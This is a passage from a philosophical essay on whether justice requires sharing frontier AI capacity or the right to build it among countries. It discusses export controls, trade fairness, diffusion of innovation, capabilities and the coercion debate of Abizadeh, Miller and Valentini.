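The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this approach. First, the WTO example seems persuasive because countries face the threat of losing markets, so coercion may be what matters. Second, when a powerful body wrongly harms weak countries, the obvious remedy is for it to stop, which requires no new principle of distribution. The second doubt is weaker against inclusion than against equal shares. Governments disagree about which chip restrictions are wrongful, and an office that hears only its own side will tend to find its restrictions justified, so a hearing is partly a way to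 find out which restrictions have to stop.

### Equal shares of what trade adds

In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), the American philosopher Aaron James argues that governments have built a common practice of relying on each other's markets to raise their national incomes. The practice creates gains that no country could have made alone, and those who take part in it can ask for a fair share. Because James bases fairness on participation in trade, he does not need to show that anyone is under threat. This matters because defenders of the WTO can say that no country has to accept its rules, as a 2014 review of the book in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* notes.

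James also uses the economist's own case for free trade. Trade can raise a country's total income while putting some of its factory workers out of a job. A government can justify this to the workers only if the winners' gains help to compensate them, so even the argument from efficiency needs some account of fair division. James proposes three principles, which a review of *Fairness in Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out:

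- *Due care*: trade must leave nobody worse off than they would be if their country had a closed economy.
- *Relative gains between countries*: trading nations should divide the gains equally, unless special claims, such as severe need, justify giving some of them more.
- *Relative gains within countries*: each nation should divide its share equally among its citizens unless there is a special reason not to.

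James's principle applies only to the gains from trade, so it can leave countries far from equal. Suppose two countries with equal populations would have incomes of 100 and 40 without trade, and trade raises these to 130 and 50. The richer country gets 30 of the 40 that trade adds. Equal division would give each country 20, for incomes of 120 and 60. The richer country would still have twice the income, and James would not consider that unfair unless the poorer country's needs gave it a claim to more.

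The second principle could still be very demanding when applied to AI. No country currently makes the most advanced AI chips alone. A closed American economy would have much weaker AI, at least for some years, so a large part of today's income from frontier AI would count as gains from trade. Even trading nations that supply nothing to the industry could then claim a share. They could not do so on Sangiovanni's view if it made claims depend on contribution.

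The size of the share depends on what each country would have achieved with a closed economy, which nobody knows. If the United States had gone ten years without imports, it might have built its own factories or spent the money on something else. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that a closed economy can serve as the benchmark at all. The AI case supports their doubt, because different guesses about what the United States would have done would lead to very different shares.

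Export controls raise another problem for James. His principles cover how to divide what trade produces, and refusing to sell chips seems to produce nothing to divide. James could answer that fairness applies to the structure of trade over time, not to each sale. Malaysia buys American goods, respects American patents, and assembles and tests chips for American companies. If the whole arrangement gives Malaysia less than its fair share, it can cite the refusal to sell it chips as part of the reason. Otherwise, the refusal gives it no complaint under this principle.

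Due care gives a more definite result for countries that already rely on foreign models. James thinks nobody should impose a risk on others without being able to compensate them if the harm occurs, and he uses this principle to argue for controls on international finance. If a hospital reorganises its work around a foreign model and then loses it overnight, its patients could end up worse off than if their country had never imported AI. By this reasoning, a supplier's government should give notice before cutting off access or pay for a backup, but the US directive of June 2026 provided neither.

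A government might reply that security restrictions have always been part of trade. WTO rules let members set aside trade commitments in order to protect essential security interests, and governments were restricting exports of powerful computers long before the current chip controls. By 1987 American officials had argued for years over whether India, which had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, could buy a supercomputer. They eventually licensed a mid-powered one. James draws his principles from an interpretation of existing practice, and the Notre Dame reviewer objects that he never explains what makes an interpretation correct. This matters because chip controls look like an unfair exception if trade exists to raise national incomes, but like part of the agreement if governments only ever agreed to trade subject to security.

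### The playing field and the patent

James's work on patents led to the most direct application of these ideas to AI. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents and copyrights. Its defenders say this makes competition fair, because a company that copies a rival's invention without paying for the research has an unfair advantage. James replies that competition is fair only if the rules give each country a fair share of the gains from trade, and that developing countries need free use of some patented ideas to get that share. James therefore considers strict patent rules unfair to them and wants to change TRIPS radically.

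*Silicon Borders*, a 2025 essay in the *Cairo Review*, extends this argument to American restrictions on chips, models and cloud services, which it calls "silicon borders". It argues that even if aimed at China, the restrictions may further disadvantage developing countries in an economy where they already do badly. Cutting off cloud access is especially powerful because a company can stop serving a country at any moment, whereas chips stay where they are after delivery, and because companies often go further than the law requires.

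The Cairo Review takes from James the principle that trade must offer fair gains to all participants. Under this principle, exclusion is wrong only because of what it does to incomes. Suppose the United States refused to sell a country any advanced chips but gave it cheap models, and enough money to bring its income up to what it would have earned with the chips. That country would have its fair gains from trade, so under this principle it would have nothing more to complain about.

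James thinks unequal rules can make a playing field level, since he would let developing countries copy inventions that rich countries must pay for. On his argument, therefore, a two-tier regime is unfair only if the lower tier gets too little out of trade, and the remedy could be money, cheaper access or freedom to copy, without permission to build. The image of a playing field could also support a complaint about exclusion itself, like that of an athlete whom officials bar from a race and then pay the prize money, but James does not use it that way. The essay does not measure how much developing countries lose because of the restrictions, so his argument shows what would make them unfair without establishing that they are.

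The essay makes two other arguments. One relies on the philosopher Laura Valentini's view that coercive economic systems must be compatible with equal respect for persons. This argument could support a complaint about exclusion itself. The other treats AI as a shared resource, as Beitz treats natural resources, although the comparison is difficult because people make chips and models.

The Cairo Review argues that frontier AI tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to develop, but serving one more user costs almost nothing. If that is right, the case for equal capacity is weaker, because it would be wasteful for every country to train its own frontier model, just as it would be for every household to lay its own water main. Governments usually regulate a water monopoly's prices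 and forbid it to disconnect people without good reason. The same approach to AI would give foreigners secure access on fair terms, while only a few developers built the models.

The essay's proposals are cautious. It recommends that dominant powers limit controls to truly strategic technologies and check whether the controls work and whether security is the real motive. It also suggests that countries in the Middle East and North Africa pool money for research centres and buy AI infrastructure together. Joint purchasing could get them better prices, but it would not help much if the seller's government refused a licence.

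### More than one ground of justice

Risse and Wollner also criticise approaches to justice that look only at trade. Mathias Risse's earlier book *On Global Justice* (2012) sets out a broader theory, in which a "ground" of justice is a feature that people share and that makes certain principles apply among them. Risse lists five grounds: membership in a state, common humanity, common ownership of the earth, membership in the global order, and subjection to the world trading system. Each has its own principles, and the demanding egalitarian ones apply only within a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because Risse thinks state coercion is far more immediate and pervasive than anything at the international level.

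Common ownership of the earth is the most unusual item on Risse's list. He argues that all human beings have a claim to the earth because nobody made it and everyone needs its land and resources to live. This claim is weaker than the equal claim Beitz defends, since it requires only that everyone have the opportunity to meet their basic needs from those shared resources. The fact that chips contain copper from the ground therefore wouldn't entitle everyone to an equal number of chips. But if data centres took so much water or electricity that people nearby could not meet their basic needs, those people could object as co-owners, even if their own government had agreed to it.

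Risse and Wollner's *On Trade Justice* (2019) later proposed a different test for trade from James's, centred on exploitation, which they understand as unfairness that comes about through power. This suits the chip market better than a comparison with closed economies, because one can often see a seller using its power without knowing what the buyer would have earned without trade. If the United States made a country drop a tax on American companies before it could buy chips, the demand might be exploitative even if the country still gained from the purchase. Refusing to sell chips for safety reasons would not necessarily be exploitative.

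If justice has several grounds, a country can have a claim on one but not on another. Switzerland has no claim from basic needs, but it could complain of exploitation if a supplier used its control of chips to extract concessions. A much poorer country might have both complaints. A two-tier regime would therefore owe different things to different countries. That seems closer to the facts than a single verdict for all of them, though it gives negotiators less guidance when the grounds conflict.

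### Inventions that spread too slowly

Trade theories treat frontier AI as one valuable product among others. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) argue that powerful inventions raise a distinct problem when only some people can get them. They start from the view, shared by most theories of justice, that extreme deprivation is presumptively unjust when people neither deserve nor choose it, and they do not try to settle which theory is right. The standard example is a cheap medicine that never reaches the people who need it.

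They then add two wrongs that well-fed people can also suffer. One is exclusion. A wheelchair user with a comfortable income can still complain of injustice if she cannot get into the courthouse. They also imagine drugs or genetic changes that let most people think and communicate well enough to cooperate in new and very productive ways. Anyone without the enhancement could hardly take part and would in effect be newly disabled. AI could have a similar effect without changing anyone's body. If companies came to negotiate contracts and run joint projects through AI agents, a company without good agents might find nobody willing to work with it.

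The other wrong is domination, which can occur when an invention gives those who have it an unjust advantage in political power. The authors' examples mostly concern power among fellow citizens, so applying the idea to relations between states extends their argument.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane doubt that a government could prevent these wrongs by forbidding the invention, because the effects of inventions are hard to predict and banned research tends to move to places with weaker rules, as happened with gene therapy. Their argument concerns bans meant to prevent injustice, but a treaty that forbade most states to build frontier AI would face similar problems. The treaty might be easier to enforce, though, because a huge cluster of scarce chips is harder to move than a small laboratory.

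They prefer to make useful inventions spread faster, and propose a treaty body called the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. It could authorise *compulsory licences*, which let other companies make a product without the patent holder's consent. The process would have several stages:

1. The institute puts an invention that is spreading too slowly on a watchlist and privately tells its producer. If nothing improves, it issues a public warning.
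2. The institute's head announces a plan to license the invention in a particular country for a limited time, perhaps one to ten years. Anyone affected can comment, and the institute must give a reasoned response.
3. An assembly votes. It might have 32 members, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and patent-holding companies. Immediate action needs a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so no single group has a veto.
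4. The producer gets a last chance to change its policy. After that, the country concerned decides whether to use the licence.

The institute would pay the patent holder a "fair price" out of its members' contributions. Paying nothing would discourage inventions for poor countries in particular, since those are the ones the institute would license. But the full monopoly price would reward the behaviour the institute exists to prevent. The case for the institute does not blame inventors for slow diffusion or assume they have a special duty to promote justice. It rests only on the claim that inventors' rights leave room for this limited interference.

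They also expect powerful states to pressure weak ones. A company or government that punished a country for using a licence, for instance by withdrawing products or threatening its aid, would go on probation and face rising penalties for repeat offences. A similar rule would help countries that buy AI from a foreign supplier and fear losing access over an unrelated dispute.

Thomas Pogge has proposed a rival plan, an international fund that would reward drug companies according to how much disease their products prevent. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane doubt that companies would trust such a fund to pay. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national product in aid, and 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded it. The same doubt applies to any bargain in which frontier states promise to share the benefits of AI. A state offered a share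 of future revenue for giving up the right to build frontier AI would be wise to ask for something harder to withdraw, such as money paid in advance.

The concerns behind the institute apply to frontier AI better than the institute does. It deals with monopoly pricing, and covers a refusal to sell only when the seller is holding out for monopoly prices. Under export controls, a government may forbid sales that the company is eager to make, and a compulsory licence does not lift that ban. Patents are also not the main barrier to copying a leading model, because companies keep the weights secret and anyone who obtained them would still need chips to run them. The proposal does allow extra payments to patent holders whose cooperation is necessary because they hold secret information. But unlike a drug licence, which can expire after ten years, copied weights cannot be reliably recalled. A safer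 version might license a few local companies to offer the model from secure data centres.

Faster diffusion can also bring these aims into conflict. Cheap access to a foreign model could relieve deprivation and let a country's companies take part in new kinds of business, but it could also increase the risk of domination by making the country more dependent on the supplier.

Papaioannou, a professor of politics and innovation at the Open University in Britain, goes further, arguing that equality matters even more in generating and applying new knowledge than in sharing the resulting products. He wants equal relations among innovators, regulators and the public. Applied across borders, this view would give people in excluded countries a claim to research posts and to some influence over what the leading companies build, even if the data centres stayed where they are.

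## Is frontier AI capacity a good that justice must distribute?

James and Papaioannou disagree about which good matters. James would be satisfied if every country gained enough income from trade, whereas Papaioannou wants people everywhere to share in producing new knowledge. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that theorists still have to settle which of AI's benefits and burdens require fair distribution, and why.

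The answer determines whether cheap AI services can make up for a country's lack of frontier capacity. They cannot if that capacity also gives its holders power, or skills that nobody can acquire any other way.

Frontier AI capacity might be a primary good, a means to basic capabilities, a productive resource, the property of its makers, a source of power over others, or equipment for a hazardous activity that nobody has a claim to pursue. Several of these descriptions may be true at once.

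### Useful whatever one's aims

Rawls's list of primary goods does not include chips or models, but some writers would add access to AI. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this idea for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks for their users with little supervision. An agent can help someone start a business, apply for a benefit or study a language, so it is useful to people with very different aims. Under the proposal called "universal basic agency" in the paper, justice requires that everyone can actually use agents of good enough quality, even if some people have better agents or more of them.

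The proposal supports a claim to use AI, but it does not easily support a claim to build it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) imagines an AI system devoted to science that spends its income on computing power. Income is the primary good in that example, and computing power is only one of the things it can buy. Similarly, the nurse in Jakarta needs an income and good tools, but it may make no difference to her whether engineers trained her diagnostic model in Indonesia or California.

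Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Rawls differently. AI systems now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, parole or a welfare payment. Gabriel argues that such systems have become part of society's basic structure, so the difference principle applies to them directly. On this view, they should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. Taxing those who gain is not enough, partly because money cannot repair every loss of self-respect that a badly designed system causes.

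Gabriel's argument is about citizens of one society. Extended across borders, it implies that people who receive a share of the revenue from foreign AI might still have a justified complaint about how the systems treat them. But because the complaint would be about design, a foreign company could answer it by consulting those people and changing the systems, without moving any chips to their country.

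### Enough for a life with dignity

The *capabilities approach*, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, judges justice by what people are able to do and be. Resources are a poor measure of this because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that everyone needs a threshold level of each to live with dignity. *AI and Social Justice* (Blog of the APA, 2023) applies this approach to AI, arguing that a just society must give everyone access to AI because some basic capabilities now depend on it.

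In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) are more concerned about harm. They argue that the AI industry puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people who may already be close to the threshold or below it. Their evidence comes from the whole supply chain. Mining for the tin in semiconductors damages farms and fish stocks on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT translated Javanese less well than French or Chinese and made up more of what it wrote.

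Sahebi and Formosa accept that other industries do similar damage and that it is hard to say where the thresholds lie in different countries. The uncertainty about thresholds is a serious problem for their argument, because their cases show that the pressure exists but not how many people it pushes below a threshold, or how many others AI lifts above one. They expect the overall effect on some vulnerable groups to be negative because the benefits will mostly go elsewhere. This forecast is plausible, but much cheaper AI could change the outcome.

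Even if Sahebi and Formosa are right, their argument does not establish a right to build frontier AI, and they do not claim one. People could reach the threshold with the help of models made abroad. Once they had, the approach would give no grounds for objecting to how far ahead the leading countries were. Sahebi and Formosa propose fair wages and safe work in the supply chain, checks before deployment on how a system will affect people's capabilities, and investment in digital infrastructure and in AI for neglected languages.

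Some of Sahebi and Formosa's other points could support stronger claims. Control over one's environment includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. They object that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China in effect write the rules on AI for everyone else. They also expect poorer countries to become more reliant on powerful foreign companies. If that reliance took important decisions away from a country's citizens, meeting the threshold would require giving those decisions back. A vote on international rules or a second supplier might be enough, and a frontier data centre would be necessary only if nothing cheaper worked.

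### Five arguments that everyone should benefit

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They hid the instrument from other doctors for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent for free.

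Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with these two inventions. Their *Central Claim* is that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, by which they mean technology that can transform many parts of life and create enormous value. An opportunity to benefit is not enough. People must actually receive something, whether useful services or a share of the money. Gabriel, who works at the AI developer Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, each with its own weak point:

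1. *Human rights.* Everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and education. If a technology is necessary for providing them, or is the best feasible way to do so, people have a claim to it. States have the first duty to act, but when they fail, the duty passes to others who can help, including the companies that control the technology. However, AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, and the claim runs out once people have what their rights guarantee. The guarantee may grow, though, if AI raises the standard of health and education that people can reasonably expect.
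2. *Beneficence.* A person who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, and developers of a powerful technology are often in that position. This argument applies even where nobody is in need. But frontier AI costs a great deal to build, and some philosophers think that helping strangers is admirable without being a duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with what the world could gain.
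3. *Birthplace.* A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. If this is unfair, fortunate people should help to reduce the unfairness, and technology is a powerful means of doing so. Critics can agree that it is unfair but deny that unfairness alone creates duties. They can also ask why the remedy should be technology when money might do. The reply is that rich countries are not sending the money.
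4. *The tree of knowledge.* AI developers rely on centuries of science, and on teachers, miners and taxpayers who are at work today. They should give something back. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people need not pay for a public benefit that simply comes their way, but AI companies collect and use public knowledge deliberately, on an industrial scale. A harder problem is that young children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share with everyone.
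5. *The world economy.* Its rules are coercive, affect everyone deeply and often treat poor countries unfairly. Those who profit from an unjust system share responsibility for correcting it, and developers have unusual power to do so. The main responsibility lies with rich states, however, and since the argument treats sharing as a remedy for injustice, it would presumably lapse in a just world economy.

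Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think any one of these arguments is decisive, but they expect the others to cover the gaps each leaves. This works well for the world's poor, whom all five arguments support, but less well for a comfortable person in Zurich, who has no unmet basic needs and was lucky in where she was born. Her claim depends on beneficence and on whatever she has contributed to the tree of knowledge, which would probably justify only a small share. The Central Claim allows for this because it gives everyone a claim to something significant without requiring equal amounts.

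It also leaves the method of distribution open. Developers could release their models, or give access away, subsidise it or sell it at affordable prices. Governments could provide AI services themselves. A proposed "Windfall Trust" would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to projects that benefit the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets will be enough, because many countries lack the infrastructure to run AI. They regard any arrangement that fails to take everyone's claim into account as presumptively unjust.

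They accept limits on sharing knowledge that can do great harm as well as great good. Developers can keep the dangerous details secret and still provide tools and services that improve people's lives. A treaty could therefore confine frontier training to three countries, forbid them to export model weights, and still satisfy the Central Claim if people everywhere received substantial benefits. The claim is much harder to reconcile with the US directive of June 2026, which withheld the services themselves.

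### What the makers can keep

A developer might answer all five arguments by saying that the people who made a model own it and may keep what it earns. International law gives this some support. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' material interests, though it also gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that effort, skill and a large contribution can justify a larger return, and reject only the claim to exclusive benefit.

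Their argument concerns how anyone comes to own an external thing. Libertarians often argue that people own what they make because they own themselves. But a property right in a thing imposes a duty on everyone else to leave it alone. Defenders of exclusive rights must therefore explain how one person, by inventing or enclosing something, can bind billions of others who never agreed to it. That is even harder to explain when those others already have claims to the thing, or when many of them helped to make it.

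A libertarian can reply that AI companies paid their suppliers and staff, and that past scientists gave their results away. That reduces what the companies owe for contributions, but it doesn't weaken the claims based on human rights or birthplace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have the stronger argument, although it doesn't determine how large the makers' share should be. It also concerns only the proceeds, so an owner who has to share them may still be free to decide who can copy the model.

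Governments that restrict exports cannot easily appeal to ownership. If makers may do as they like with their products, a chip company refused a licence to sell to a Malaysian buyer has as much reason to complain as the buyer. The same principle would let Malaysians build whatever they could with chips they had bought. Property rights can justify a company in keeping its model to itself, but a government that overrides willing sellers needs some other justification.

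### Reasons to build as well as benefit

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, argue for a just distribution of opportunities to lead AI development, because including people from poorer countries in an industry that others run is not enough. When they wrote, much of that inclusion consisted of labelling data. Workers for the company Samasource earned about $8 a day in jobs that taught them few technical skills and did not lead to better work. Large American companies had also opened laboratories abroad, but a survey of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found that 68 per cent of the labs and only 32 per cent of the staff were outside the United States.

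One of their reasons is that outsiders make mistakes about places they do not know. Image-recognition systems trained mainly on American and European photographs were worse at recognising bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan than those from the United States. Better data might correct that error, but the people who lead a project also choose which problems it should solve, and they may never think of the ones that matter most in Addis Ababa. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, states that it does not support the "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers".

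Another reason is that people learn by doing. South Korea was far poorer than the United States in the 1960s. Its government protected and subsidised new industries until companies such as Samsung could compete abroad, and by 2000 the country had closed much of the gap. Chan and colleagues recommend a similar policy for AI, with public spending on education and infrastructure, funds for domestic developers and limits on the role of foreign companies. They warn that without skilled workers or a capable government, the policy can fail and even leave a country with less industry than before. The argument about learning is a difficulty for anyone who thinks it is enough to share the benefits of AI, because if engineers can learn a skill only by building things, they will not learn it by receiving finished models.

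The events of June 2026 made it obvious that a supplier might cut a country off, a danger that Chan and colleagues do not discuss. As Sharp and colleagues point out, customers who use a model on its provider's servers also have little control over updates. They add that governments might one day restrict foreign sales to weaker "export versions" of AI agents that are less able to plan or act alone. A country that builds its own models avoids these risks, though it may still depend on foreign chips.

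All three reasons depend on treating frontier capacity as a productive resource, like farmland or a steelworks. The owner of a steelworks receives its profits, decides what it makes and gains experience in running it. Sahebi and Formosa cite research that traces global inequality to unequal ownership of productive assets. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls preferred a society where ownership of such assets is widespread over one where a few people own them and the rest receive welfare payments. He had citizens in mind, so applying this preference to countries extends his view.

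Even so, a country can hold a productive resource outside its own territory. Indonesia could own part of a data centre in Texas, help to appoint its managers and send engineers to work there. It would gain income, influence and experience without a development right of its own. This would not protect it if an American government decided to shut Indonesians out. To guard against this, the partners would need a site in a country they all trusted, or copies of the model in several places.

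These reasons are also stronger for AI in general than for frontier AI. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of what they want does not require the most capable systems. Research posts, local companies, models for local languages and systems that run on a ministry's own machines are all possible well behind the frontier. The case for frontier capacity is convincing only if people cannot learn the important skills on smaller systems, or if being second-best has serious disadvantages of its own, which is partly an empirical question for economics.

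### When a better model is a weapon

Second-best tools are a serious disadvantage in a contest, where AI is a *positional good*, meaning that its value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. If two governments use AI agents to negotiate a trade agreement, for example, an improvement in one side's agent may mean a worse deal for the other. The same is true of cyberattack and defence, and of bidding for contracts. Many other uses of AI are not positional. A correct diagnosis is worth as much to a patient in Jakarta whether or not patients in Ohio get one too.

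Sharp and colleagues argue that such contests make AI agents different from earlier technologies. Agents can bargain and plan directly against one another, and an organisation that can afford more of them can often pursue more options at once. Their paper is mainly about people and companies, but they expect similar effects between states.

This creates a problem for universal basic agency. A guaranteed minimum is enough to help someone fill in a tax form, but it may be worth very little against an opponent with a thousand better agents. Sharp and colleagues treat regulating such gaps as a separate research task. The same distinction matters for bargains between countries. A lower-tier country that received last year's models free could improve its hospitals and schools and still lose every negotiation with the country that supplied them.

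Positional goods also complicate the difference principle, because giving one person more of them can make other people worse off even if those people keep everything they had. In principle, justice might even favour weakening the leading systems, since that would reduce the advantage they give.

More builders would not necessarily solve the problem. If five countries had frontier AI, the other 190 or so might face five powerful states instead of two. They could bargain with competing suppliers, which would help, but the rivalry might also hurt them. Belfield warns that other states may fear that a national AI project will undermine their security, sovereignty, prosperity and prestige. The power that frontier AI brings is therefore a good reason to object to one country's monopoly, but a poor reason for every country to have frontier AI of its own. Restrictions on how leading states may use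 their advantage could protect a weak country more than a small data centre would.

### An activity that needs permission

The discussion so far has treated building AI as a good that some countries lack. But it can also endanger people who have no part in it, and a claim to do something dangerous needs more support than the fact that others do it. Someone whose neighbour stores explosives in a cellar, for example, still needs permission to do the same, and the authorities may refuse if the storage is unsafe.

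If frontier development is like this, the countries that build frontier AI must justify doing so. The United States and China expose people everywhere to the risks of their systems, while a country without frontier AI imposes no such risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that having risk imposed on them might also give people a claim to compensation. On this view, Indonesians' complaint against the two-tier regime is that other countries are building dangerous systems that can reach them over the internet, and permission to build another dangerous system would not address it.

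This description gives the current leaders no special right to continue, just as having stored explosives for years does not entitle someone to be the only person in town who stores them. If safety is the reason for restricting development, those who can develop frontier AI most safely should build it, under inspection by the people they put at risk. A leading country that does not accept inspection cannot consistently cite the hazard as a reason to stop others.

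A hazardous activity may still be worth allowing. Driving kills many people, but societies allow it because it is so useful. They require drivers to have a licence, and they offer the driving test to everyone on the same terms.

### A liberty, an income or an office

Suppose a treaty allows three countries to build frontier AI and forbids the rest. In return, the three pay enough to make the world's poorest people better off than they would be under any treaty with equal development rights. For someone who extends Rawls's principles across borders, whether this is just depends on how they classify the right to develop frontier AI. If it is a basic liberty, which Rawls ranks above any gain in income, the payments cannot make the treaty just. If it is more like wealth, the treaty is just because the poorest do best under it.

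There is a serious case for treating frontier AI capacity as a liberty. Gabriel notes that Rawls's list of liberties can vary with a society's technology, and suggests that a right to privacy may now belong on it because AI makes intrusion so easy. A freedom to develop AI might be another addition. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, describe AI development as an expression of human creativity and scientific progress, and connect it to artistic, expressive and economic freedom. They also appeal to the right to development, declared by the United Nations in 1986, which covers contributing to progress as well as enjoying it. They count trade restrictions among the barriers that can exclude whole nations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the claim on behalf of states, and calls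 for safeguarding the right of all countries to develop and use AI equally.

A comparison with political rights makes this more persuasive. Most citizens will never stand for parliament, and few would win if they did, but no payment could justify a law that barred one ethnic group from standing, because the law would mark its members as inferior. A treaty that allows only three countries to build frontier AI could insult the rest in the same way, even if most of them could never afford to build it.

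The case against is stronger, at least for the right to build itself. Rawls denies that owning the means of production is a basic liberty, and a cluster of several hundred thousand chips is a means of production. Researchers could still think, publish, teach and build smaller systems if their country gave up the largest training runs, so the freedoms that Kriebitz and colleagues describe would mostly survive. They themselves say that the right to development has limits, and some Western states do not accept that it is legally binding.

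Rawls also gives liberty strict priority only once a society has reached reasonably favourable conditions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. It would be hard to tell those people to give up a large gain in income to preserve a permission that their governments have no means of using. And if only equality of the right mattered, a worldwide ban would satisfy it as well as worldwide permission.

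A licence to build frontier AI is more like a public office than like wealth, because it confers authority and responsibility as well as income. Rawls accepts that judges and surgeons have powers that other people lack, provided that the inequality benefits the worst-off and everyone has a fair chance of getting those jobs. If we treat the right to develop frontier AI in the same way, gains for the poor can justify giving it to only a few countries, but they cannot justify preventing others from qualifying. Fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle, so a country that was able and willing to meet the safety conditions could still object to its exclusion, however generous the payments it received.

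This comparison also accounts for most of what is right in the argument about status. A would-be surgeon has reason to feel that society ranks her as an inferior human being if the examiners refuse to admit her because of her nationality, but not if she fails the examination. Belfield's certificates, which any state could earn, would avoid that insult. But for the opportunity to be fair, countries would also need help with the enormous cost of qualifying, perhaps through shared data centres and training for engineers.

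The comparison is least helpful if more countries qualify than can safely build. A hospital can usually appoint another surgeon, but a treaty might have to limit development to three countries even if ten were equally competent. It might then be fairest to run the sites jointly or rotate control of them. Rotation would be difficult because a country that had controlled frontier AI for five years would have to hand it over when its turn ended.

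## Do restrictions on foreigners create duties of justice towards them?

A government that stops another country from building frontier AI has to explain what entitles it to do so, and statists have no ready answer. An examining board can bar someone from practising surgery because the law she lives under gives it that authority, but few countries have accepted any comparable authority over whether they may build frontier AI.

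Even if, as statists argue, Americans owe Malaysians no equal share of what American companies earn, it doesn't follow that Americans may stop Malaysians from earning the same for themselves. A farmer who owes the neighbours none of the harvest still may not block their road to the seed merchant. Preventing people from building AI takes away something they could otherwise have had, which declining to share with them does not.

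*Non-assistance* here means failing to give people an option they would otherwise lack. *Prevention* means removing an option that was open to them. *Coercion*, in the ordinary sense, means using force or threats to make people comply. Philosophers disagree about whether prevention is a kind of coercion, and therefore about how much justification it needs. Much of this debate is about immigration, and applying it to chips is an inference.

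### Borders, restaurants and export licences

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that foreigners are entitled to a say in a state's border controls:

1. Coercion always intrudes on people's autonomy, because it subjects them to someone else's will.
2. Democrats therefore hold that a state must justify its coercion to everyone subject to it, through institutions in which those people can take part as free equals.
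3. Border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.
4. Foreigners must therefore have a part in making the border rules, or in deciding to leave those rules to the citizens.

This includes a Zambian who never wants to visit the United States, just as a law against murder applies to people who would never kill anyone. But Abizadeh does not rely on the broader principle that everyone affected by a policy should have a say in it. The difference matters for chips because an American export rule can change a Malaysian engineer's career without anyone threatening her.

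Abizadeh argues that using or threatening force against a person is enough to make an act coercive, though he leaves open that other methods may also count. An American exporter who deliberately breaks the chip rules can go to prison, but a foreign buyer whose supplier obeys them only goes without the chips. His argument is therefore much stronger against border guards than against export licences.

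The nationalist David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguishes coercion, which makes people do a particular thing, from prevention, which closes one option and leaves others open. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she will go to any restaurant with him except a certain Thai one. She prevents him from eating there with her, but she does not coerce him. Miller argues that prevention need not undermine people's autonomy if they still have an adequate range of options. On this view, border controls restrict foreigners' freedom but don't give them a right to take part in making those controls.

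In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. This threat is obviously coercive, even though Peter can still eat anywhere else. Abizadeh adds that a law against murder also closes one option and leaves the rest open. If prevention needed no democratic justification, much of criminal and property law would need none either.

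Each of them is right about his own version of the story. Threats of violence need justifying however many options remain, while Jane's refusal to come along needs little justification. Many export controls fall between these versions. Suppose Jane tells the restaurant that if it serves Peter, she will make sure no wine merchant in town supplies it again. She has done more than refuse to join Peter, although she has not threatened him and he can eat elsewhere.

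Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011) defines coercion in a way that covers this case. On her account, an agent coerces people, even without threatening them, if it foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial limits on the freedom they would have had without its intervention. Eating the last biscuit is too trivial to count. A chief executive who dismisses half the staff to save the company does coerce them in this sense and owes them an explanation, though she may have a good one.

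Valentini argues that systems of rules can also coerce. Without unemployment insurance, employees whom a chief executive dismisses may have to take any job on any terms. The chief executive is not to blame for that; everyone who supports the rules is responsible. She calls this *systemic coercion* and thinks it triggers principles of socio-economic justice between countries as well as within them. The chip market is a plausible example. Chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and one Dutch company's machines, though no single agent decided that they should. This dependence, together with trade and patent rules, limits what Malaysia can do.

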